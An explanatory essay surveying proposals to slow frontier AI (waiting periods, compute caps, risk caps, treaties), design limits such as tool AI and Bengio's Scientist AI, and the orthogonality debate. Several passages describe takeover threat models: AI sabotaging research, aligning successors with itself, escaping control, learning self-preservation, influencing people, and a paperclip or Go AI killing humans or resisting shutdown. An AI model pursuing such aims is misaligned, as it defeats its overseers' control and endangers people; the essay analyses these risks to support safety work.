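Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that the delay helped the company move staff to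 security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The company itself decides when either measure ends, although outside evaluators now work with it.

These waits would delay AI development less than one might expect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated their effect with a computer model of AI progress maintained by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated the delay to superintelligence using a separate run of the same model.

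| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If developers could release many minor upgrades without triggering the wait, the delays would be shorter.

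According to Gould and Bostock, the waits slow development so little because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If better models doubled the speed of AI research every six months, researchers who had to use a two-month-old model would still work at about 79% of full speed. If research speed doubled every two months, they would work at half speed. A waiting period therefore slows research more when self-improvement is fast, which is when its supporters most want it to.

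The six-week pretraining delay has an even smaller effect. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop the research used in it. Its staff can spend the six weeks improving their methods with existing models and apply those improvements to the run that starts in January, so the company makes up most of the lost time. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new model. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security repairs, whose value does not depend on how much later superintelligence arrives.

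In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In Gould and Bostock's run, even the 60-day rule adds only about four months. To reach Amodei's target, the agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait, or the law would need other limits as well.

### Limits on research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes stronger limits that the US government could impose without an international agreement. Under one option, a company could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or to align its successor with itself. The public would also probably get to use each model before it started to speed up research. Auditors with access to the company's systems would have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research.

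Another option restricts how companies use their computing power. A company would have to use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that cheated by using this share to improve its models would pay for all the work and give its competitors the benefits. Requiring companies to use 100% of their computing power for customers would stop frontier training, and the group suggests this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

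In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler cap on capabilities research. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research has to move most of that share to serving customers and safety work.

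Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. Cotra's formula for research output gives a rough sense of why. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts the computing power for this research by a factor of about 4.3, which halves output if the amount of labour stays the same. But the cap also covers the computing power that runs AI researchers, so labour would fall too and research would slow further. Larsen and Dean think a year is still most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

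A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a deployment lag, which delays the use of new models, has more effect later, when new models make a bigger difference to research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap but would combine the two if it were politically feasible.

How long such limits could last again depends on China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in capability by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. The United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

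### Risk caps and safety cases

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's activities cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to stay below, say, 1% a month.

The group derives this figure from an example. At full speed, AI might take 18 months to go from doing all of a company's programming to beating top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period. Regulation might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high, since American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure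 per flight hour.

A monthly cap on risk doesn't limit the total risk. If the same three companies each stayed at 1% a month for three years, their combined risk would be about 66%. Slower progress helps under this rule only if it lowers the monthly risk or leads sooner to a point where the danger is over.

Today's nearest equivalent is the safety case, a reasoned argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company has to stop until it can answer them. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models might go ahead with official approval. Westover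 also thinks judging each model before use would miss other dangers, such as spies stealing a company's methods. A company that promises to stop when things become dangerous is also less believable than one that slows down now, so it would have more trouble winning over rivals.

METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had stayed below a warning threshold show that these judgements are already open to dispute. A fixed cap on computing power, however, treats harmless and dangerous advances alike. The AI Futures Project concedes that a cap would add most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when smarter AI could help with safety research. Which rule is better therefore depends on how good the assessors are. While their methods are this immature, a cap has the advantage that an auditor can check compliance by adding up computing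 power.

### Slowing down and stopping

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks slowing to either speed is not enough and the driver has to stop the car.

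Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that by 84 days, more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock calculated. He calls this estimate generous because it assumes no progress during each wait. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

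The objection is strongest if extra time doesn't make the next model safer. Suppose each of six generations carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 47%, however long the generations take. If researchers used the added time to halve each generation's risk, the total would fall to about 26%. Slowing down would then be well worth it, but Häggström would still have good reason to ask why anyone should continue.

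Lifland would also pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He argues that an international agreement is probably necessary because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

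### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes such an agreement in detail in *AI 2040*, a scenario like *AI 2027* but offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Companies in several countries then advance slowly under the deal. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, governments pause further progress, and in 2040 they let development towards superintelligence resume.

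The two governments would verify each other's compliance. Companies would also have to publish nearly everything about their work except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework".

The plan assumes that safety research and institutions can catch up in about ten years, and that AI below superintelligence is safe enough to use for part of that time. The promised outcome is that superintelligence arrives when the world is ready for it, with power spread across several companies and countries.

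A long deal also carries a risk. If chips that nobody may use to improve AI pile up, a collapse of the deal could lead to very rapid progress. The proposal therefore includes a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". It also depends heavily on governments accepting the danger from AI early enough to sign in 2029. Kokotajlo grants that the audience probably won't listen, but thinks it is worth saying what would be good.

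### A halt until superintelligence is safe

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

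The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic calculations a training run performs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, there are no restrictions on the size of the run.

This ceiling is low enough that nobody could train a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 high-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the ceiling. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the ones they monitor.

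A ceiling on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues report that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling five years from now would match a run today that used about 240 times as much computing power. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research needs far less equipment than training does, so this ban would be more intrusive and harder to enforce than the ceiling.

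The halt would last until people can develop superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues assume that danger grows with capability and that developers are too far from a solution to continue. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so people who are less pessimistic than they are could still support a halt. They admit that it would sacrifice benefits, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they believe the present course would create more. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

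### When restraint helps and when it backfires

Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would hold AI development back quite a lot, especially as systems became powerful enough to transform the world. Some opponents admit that survival might require a slowdown but still reject one. Carlsmith writes that, in cases where survival does require it, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". An opponent can avoid this charge by denying that such cases are realistic, or by arguing that attempts at restraint would make them more likely.

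He considers limits on computing power the most practical form of restraint. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control. Research on methods is much harder to monitor. As methods improve, any chips outside an agreement's control become more dangerous, so the agreement may work only for a limited time.

Another difficulty with an agreement that lets AI advance in approved steps is that international inspectors may be unable to judge whether a system is safe without learning how it works, and rivals could then copy it. Countries might refuse to share that much, or might put development under one central project. Carlsmith worries especially about this concentration of power, because an institution strong enough to hold back AI everywhere might also decide who benefits from it.

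He is equally concerned that democracies could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. A badly designed slowdown could also fail to make anyone safer and provoke a political backlash that makes a better slowdown harder to introduce. And if advances build up during a long halt and then arrive together, society has less time to adapt to each one.

These dangers mostly concern the use of restraint, while Carlsmith most strongly supports creating the ability to use it, which he calls "building the brakes". Governments could develop ways to track chips and audit companies now, and decide later whether the evidence justifies a halt. This is close to what the 1,386 employees requested, but it only helps if the warning comes early enough. Governments, like Häggström's driver, might not see the danger in time to use the brakes.

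## Can limits on the kind of system replace limits on pace?

Slowing AI down postpones dangerous systems but doesn't change what developers build. Other proposals would change the design, on the theory that the worst dangers come from a combination of properties, so a system that lacks one of them could be very capable at much lower risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several things a designer could restrict, including how much a system knows outside one field, what actions it can take, how far ahead it can plan and whether it pursues goals at all. If such restrictions work, developers could keep raising capability without first solving alignment for every kind of AI.

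### Aguirre's tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute risks arise when a system combines all three at or above the level of top human experts. A system that answered any question as well as an expert but never acted on its own would not be AGI in this sense, although definitions based only on task performance might include it.

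Systems with one or two of the properties can be what Aguirre calls tool AI, provided people can control them. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous but weak, and a question-answering system can be general and highly intelligent but passive. Aguirre compares tool AI to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger, so he does not claim that tools are harmless. He also wants developers to combine limited components into larger systems that are general and capable, with people making the important decisions. Where a system does act alone, its developer should estimate the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate. Mathematical proof might eventually provide that justification, but so far it works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

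Aguirre proposes preventing superintelligence with two caps on computing power. The first would limit the total computation that goes into any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 1,000 times the training ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The second would limit any system's speed to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he converts to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips could enforce the caps by connecting only to approved chips, or by stopping after a set amount of computation until a regulator reauthorizes them.

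These caps limit capability level, so Aguirre's scheme does not rely only on limiting the kind of system. Like MIRI's ceiling, they would weaken as methods improve, and Aguirre accepts that regulators might have to lower them. He also doubts that caps this high would stop AGI, and relies on liability and licensing to do that.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre judges tool AI "probably manageable" as long as it stays comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, have since become many times longer, so his judgment covers much weaker tools than developers could build today.

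### Weak by design

One way to stay out of Aguirre's danger zone is to limit a system's intelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes keeping a general system no more capable than an average person by restricting its memory and computing power. Trazzi and Yampolskiy consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the system could then hold a copy of Wikipedia. They would also slow its processing to human speed and give it some human biases, such as the planning fallacy, which might make it mishandle a plan to take over.

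They have serious doubts about their own proposal. A system under such tight limits might not be generally intelligent at all, and preventing it from improving itself might be very difficult. A machine limited to the brain's number of operations per second could still outthink a person if it used better algorithms. Even if everything worked, developers could stop at this design but couldn't use it to build a safe superintelligence.

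### Many services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought developers could reach superintelligence without building a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job and together can do any job, including developing new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it takes in one text, produces another and is then finished. Drexler expects a system with a bounded task like this to become less dangerous as developers optimise it harder, because optimising for quality and low cost removes whatever doesn't help with translation.

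AI could still speed up its own development. Some services would look for better algorithms, others would test them, and the results would improve the next generation of services, so no single system would have to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks this basic research could run very fast with little human involvement, because its results don't affect the outside world until somebody builds an application. People would supervise the applications, and independent services could check each other's work. If he is right, a limit on pace would mostly delay useful research.

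Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that can develop anything can also develop a dangerous agent, and he expects somebody to build AGI unless others prevent it. He hopes that superintelligent security services will already exist by then. He also wants more research on whether many interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

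Since 2019 the industry has moved only partly in Drexler's direction. Companies sell AI as a service, but a single general-purpose model now often translates, writes software and plans its own work. This suggests that developers find generality more convenient than he expected, though it doesn't refute him, because his framework allows agents that do bounded tasks.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead proposes removing goals. His Scientist AI would explain the world and predict events without trying to change them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives from it, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, which encourages the models to influence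 people. The central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, would avoid both.

1. Software sorts the training data into facts and records of what people said. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts. "Red is the best color" enters the data only as the fact that a particular person said it.
2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. When the data show that someone claimed X, the truth of X must be among the explanations it considers, so it learns to judge claims as well as to predict who will make them.
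3. Developers never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, for what happens after it gives an answer.
4. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm with and without the release. If the answer raises the risk too much, the system withholds it.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the third step with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. In training, the Predictor would gain nothing by influencing outcomes this way. For the fourth step, LawZero imagines a user asking whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and answering carries a 30% chance of harm. The rule compares the odds of harm with and without an answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds by about 42.

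Bengio and his co-authors expect this kind of AI to become safer as it becomes more capable. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to it. They also offer a mathematical bound on what could go wrong before it gets there:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that score equally well on the training objective, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in 1,000. The team argues that R is tiny because a catastrophe would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. It also argues that C is small because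 training never rewards harmful outcomes.

These are arguments, and nobody has measured either number for a real system. The theorem assumes that training does not strongly favour dangerous Predictors, which is close to what a sceptic would dispute. It also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or the safety of any agent people build around the Predictor. Everything else depends on the first training step, which is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm.

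By late 2026 the project had considerable support but no product. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million, according to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026). *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article Be Giant published in November, gives 2027 as the date for the first working products.

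Their first job will be to watch other companies' AI. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would forecast the consequences, and the surrounding software would allow the patch only if the risks were below set limits. LawZero hopes to build an alternative to agents in the longer term, but one of its leaders says in The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that a completely new model might come "maybe at the end".

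### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is a matter of degree, so a rule against agents has to specify how much autonomy it allows. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distinguish five levels of autonomy by what the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
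| Simple processor | Only its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which branch of the program runs | What each branch does |
| Tool call | How the program's functions run | Which functions it runs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code that it writes and runs | Little or nothing |

Mitchell and her co-authors reviewed research and product marketing to see how each level affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They conclude that risk rises with each level. When a simple processor makes a mistake, it prints a wrong answer, but a multi-step agent can act on the mistake and compound it. Some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, also rise. They therefore accept partly autonomous systems and oppose only the top level, where they find no clear benefit to outweigh the harm.

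Their analysis is a reasoned survey and doesn't measure how often systems at each level cause damage, so it can't show that the risk jumps at the line they chose. The line is also hard to apply. Coding agents now routinely write and run their own code, which would make them fully autonomous according to the table. But Mitchell and her co-authors define full autonomy as doing so beyond predefined constraints, so an agent confined to a sealed test computer might be acceptable, and a ban would then depend on how well that computer confines the agent.

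### Why tools become agents

The main objection to all these proposals is that agents are more useful than tools, so companies will build them anyway. Suppose a job has 60 steps, and each takes an AI one minute to do and a person five minutes to approve. The job takes six hours with approvals and one hour without. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes about five hours with approvals and six minutes without. Approvals now make the job 51 times as long, up from six times, so in this example the incentive to remove the person grows as the AI becomes more capable.

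Aguirre largely accepts this argument and treats it as a reason for government action. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to decide faster and better. The executive repeatedly gets good advice without understanding how the AI reached it, and ends up just clicking "yes, go ahead". But Drexler thinks competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions. His view seems more plausible while executives can still tell good strategic advice from bad.

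Turning a tool into an agent is also technically easy. A short program can ask a predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the action and ask again. Bengio and his co-authors say that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. So if a developer releases a model without goals, a customer could build an agent from it the same day.

Consumer products have already moved in this direction. In early 2025 Mitchell and her co-authors reported that technology companies had held back agents that could buy things on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. By December 2026 OpenAI was offering subscribers who pay $20 a month agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's chief executive said that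 more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). These sign-ups don't show that people trust the agent with important decisions. Still, the companies' restraint over purchases lasted less than two years, which gives little reason to rely on voluntary limits.

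Aguirre's first reply is to make agents more expensive for their developers. A company that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system would face strict liability and pay for harm even if nobody could prove it was careless. Its executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A developer that left out one of the three properties, or showed that its system was safe, would return to ordinary liability. This could work well for harms such as drained bank accounts. It is weaker against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and the courts may not survive to make it pay. Aguirre himself says liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and wants licences that require the most capable systems to meet safety guarantees before anyone develops them.

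A ban on agents would be more direct than a cap on computing power, but harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a few lines of code may be enough to turn a tool into an agent. A ban could still stop large companies from selling agents to millions of people and from training models specifically to act alone. Like a pause, it would also need rival countries to comply.

The remaining reply is that tools are good enough for most needs. Aguirre points out that many superhuman systems, such as those that play games or make scientific predictions, are narrow. He would give such tools to the millions of existing scientists, and accepts that some cures would arrive later. Society may be better off accepting that delay, but a company that breaks the limits still gains an advantage over those that follow them, so the limits need enforcement even if tools are good enough.

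LawZero's guardrail avoids this problem by letting companies build agents and checking what the agents do, but it has to be ready in time. LawZero's first products are due in 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher if nobody deliberately slows down. If both dates hold, an untried guardrail would soon have to check the actions of agents more capable than any it had been tested on, so LawZero would also have good reason to want a slower pace.

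## Does greater intelligence bring better aims?

Limits on AI would matter much less if systems acquired better aims as they became more intelligent. Some philosophers think this could happen because a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is right and act on it. Some engineers instead expect people to give smarter systems safe aims, since nobody has much use for unsafe ones.

### The argument from moral insight

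Suppose that people discover moral truths in the way they discover mathematical ones. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, so it should also be better at ethics. If its developers had told it to make paperclips, it would see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong, and it would choose a better goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three claims that have to be true for this to work:

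1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone wants (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which ones are true (a kind of moral cognitivism).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth will act on it (a kind of moral internalism).

Relativists hold that a goal is good or bad only by somebody's standards, so there are no objective moral truths for an AI to discover.

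Other critics accept that moral truths exist but doubt that intelligence is enough to find them. *Against Coercion* (2026) treats moral realism as one of two routes to "natural alignment" but gives it only "a decent chance" of working, because nobody knows what the moral truths are or how an AI would discover them.

The philosopher David Hume thought that knowledge of right and wrong motivates no one by itself, because a belief leads to action only when combined with a desire. Häggström imagines an AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing all humans would violate the Ten Commandments and respond, "Yes, but so what".

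Someone can find all three claims plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

Human safety would also depend on what the moral truths are. Häggström cites a passage in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about the possibility that only pleasure matters. A perfectly moral AI would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. If designers could still choose the AI's values, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and animals and convert nearly everything else. If the moral truth has a 70% chance of favouring human survival, the 34% falls to 24%.

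A morally better AI might also be less aligned. *Against Coercion* points out that an AI that knew the moral truth would depart from human values wherever those values were mistaken. Its developers would see it disobey them and might not be able to tell whether its values were better or worse than theirs.

The philosopher David Chalmers presented the underlying dispute in 2010 as one between Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought a perfectly rational being could want anything, whereas Kant thought some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an AI that rapidly became more intelligent would also rapidly become more moral.

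Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain, and he saw gaps in the hopeful reading of Kant. Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality, in which case a system could excel at science and planning without being rational in his sense. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2015) adds that Kant's argument would apply only to agents with conscious goals and values, which a machine might lack even if it were extremely good at getting results.

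### What the orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put the view that intelligence doesn't determine goals into its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where possible agents can lie almost anywhere. So more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal.

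A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, with a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

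The thesis doesn't require Hume to be right that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some can, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become very intelligent without acquiring them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. *The domain of orthogonality* argues instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the graph.

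That disagreement depends on how much moral understanding a good planner needs. An AI that deals with people needs some, because it has to predict what they will consider wrong. But a successful con artist can predict this too, without being motivated to avoid it.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't mean designers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips, so the thesis alone does not predict disaster. To predict disaster, we also need reasons to think that developers are likely to produce a system with harmful aims and that it could pursue them against resistance. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim about possibility and then arguing as if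 they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

*Arguing orthogonality, published form* first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are physically possible. It then tries to extend this claim to the AI that people could build. It argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines. This makes the orthogonality thesis more relevant to AI development, but developers won't choose at random among the goals they could give an AI.

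Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. This seems less obvious now that developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing. They can easily produce a model that talks like a considerate person, but it is much harder to tell whether it has the values it expresses.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and goals as unrealistic and concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, because an organism learns what it needs to know to survive and flourish. But those values serve the organism's own survival and growth, which can conflict with the interests of others. If training ties an AI's intelligence to its values in a similar way, the values will depend on what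 the training rewarded. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make those values better, even if the two are closely connected.

### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument for existential risk. They summarise that argument as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
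- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

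They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. People can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons. A system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same, so it is no longer clear that the system could have just any goal.

Instrumental intelligence, on the other hand, isn't obviously dangerous. A chess program finds excellent moves but has no information about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about that world and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this couldn't also ask whether winning is worth it. They find it arbitrary that their imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, can supposedly work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

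Häggström replies that the program could consider both thoughts but would judge them by its goal. An AI with the goal of making paperclips will judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by whether it leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its present goal.

An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips might change that goal under pressure. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker accepts because this results in more paperclips, so it changes its final goal without any moral insight.

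Greater intelligence could even make it harder for a Go-playing program to accept the moral claim that some things are more important than winning. If "important" means important for winning at Go, the claim is false, and an intelligent system avoids false beliefs. To reach a different conclusion, the program would need a standard of importance that doesn't depend on its goal, and a reason to care about that standard. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which proponents of the moral-insight argument deny.

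The reply answers the charge of ambiguity, since a system can take a wider view of the world purely to reach its goal. But the reply works best for a system with one clear goal. People have many vague and conflicting goals, and Häggström himself says it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. If training gives an AI a similar mixture, reflection might well change what it pursues, and nobody could be sure the change would be for the better.

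Häggström describes a possibility between the two extremes, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI that reflects on and revises its goals might settle on one of several end points, depending on the goals it started with. Designers would then need to find out which end points are good and start the AI close to one of them. If reflection works this way, alignment research done before the AI becomes superintelligent would matter a great deal.

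Müller and Cannon don't conclude that advanced AI will be safe. They say highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people design or use it badly, and that they could be wrong about the argument.

### Safe aims by design

The engineering argument is that people can design AI to have safe goals, whether or not moral truths exist. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom that people wrongly imagine AI will have human motives. He said it won't want to dominate anyone because "we'll design them not to". He called building such a system without guardrails "extremely stupid", like giving a car a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. His argument fits well with the orthogonality thesis, because if intelligence can go with almost any goal, engineers can in principle give a very intelligent system a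 safe one.

The market could give developers a reason to make AI safer as it becomes more intelligent. An assistant that sometimes empties its owner's bank account is of little use, however clever it is. On this view, customers will trust an AI with bigger jobs only if it does what they intend, so developers that want to sell more capable systems will have to make them safer.

For this to work, engineers must know how to give a system the aims they intend. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His proposed "objective-driven AI" would learn how the world works and plan its actions to fulfil objectives its designers had built in. He conceded in the interview that nobody had yet demonstrated it. Commercial pressure can make engineers look for a solution, but they may still build very capable systems by other means before they find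 one.

Buyers must also be able to recognise an unsafe system, since a hidden fault does not reduce sales. The damage must also affect the people who build or buy the system. If an agent does its owner's job well by breaking into a stranger's computer, the owner may be satisfied.

Every developer able to build a dangerous system has to take enough care. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of getting it right, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. One failure in ten companies might be tolerable for ordinary products, but not for a system that could permanently take control.

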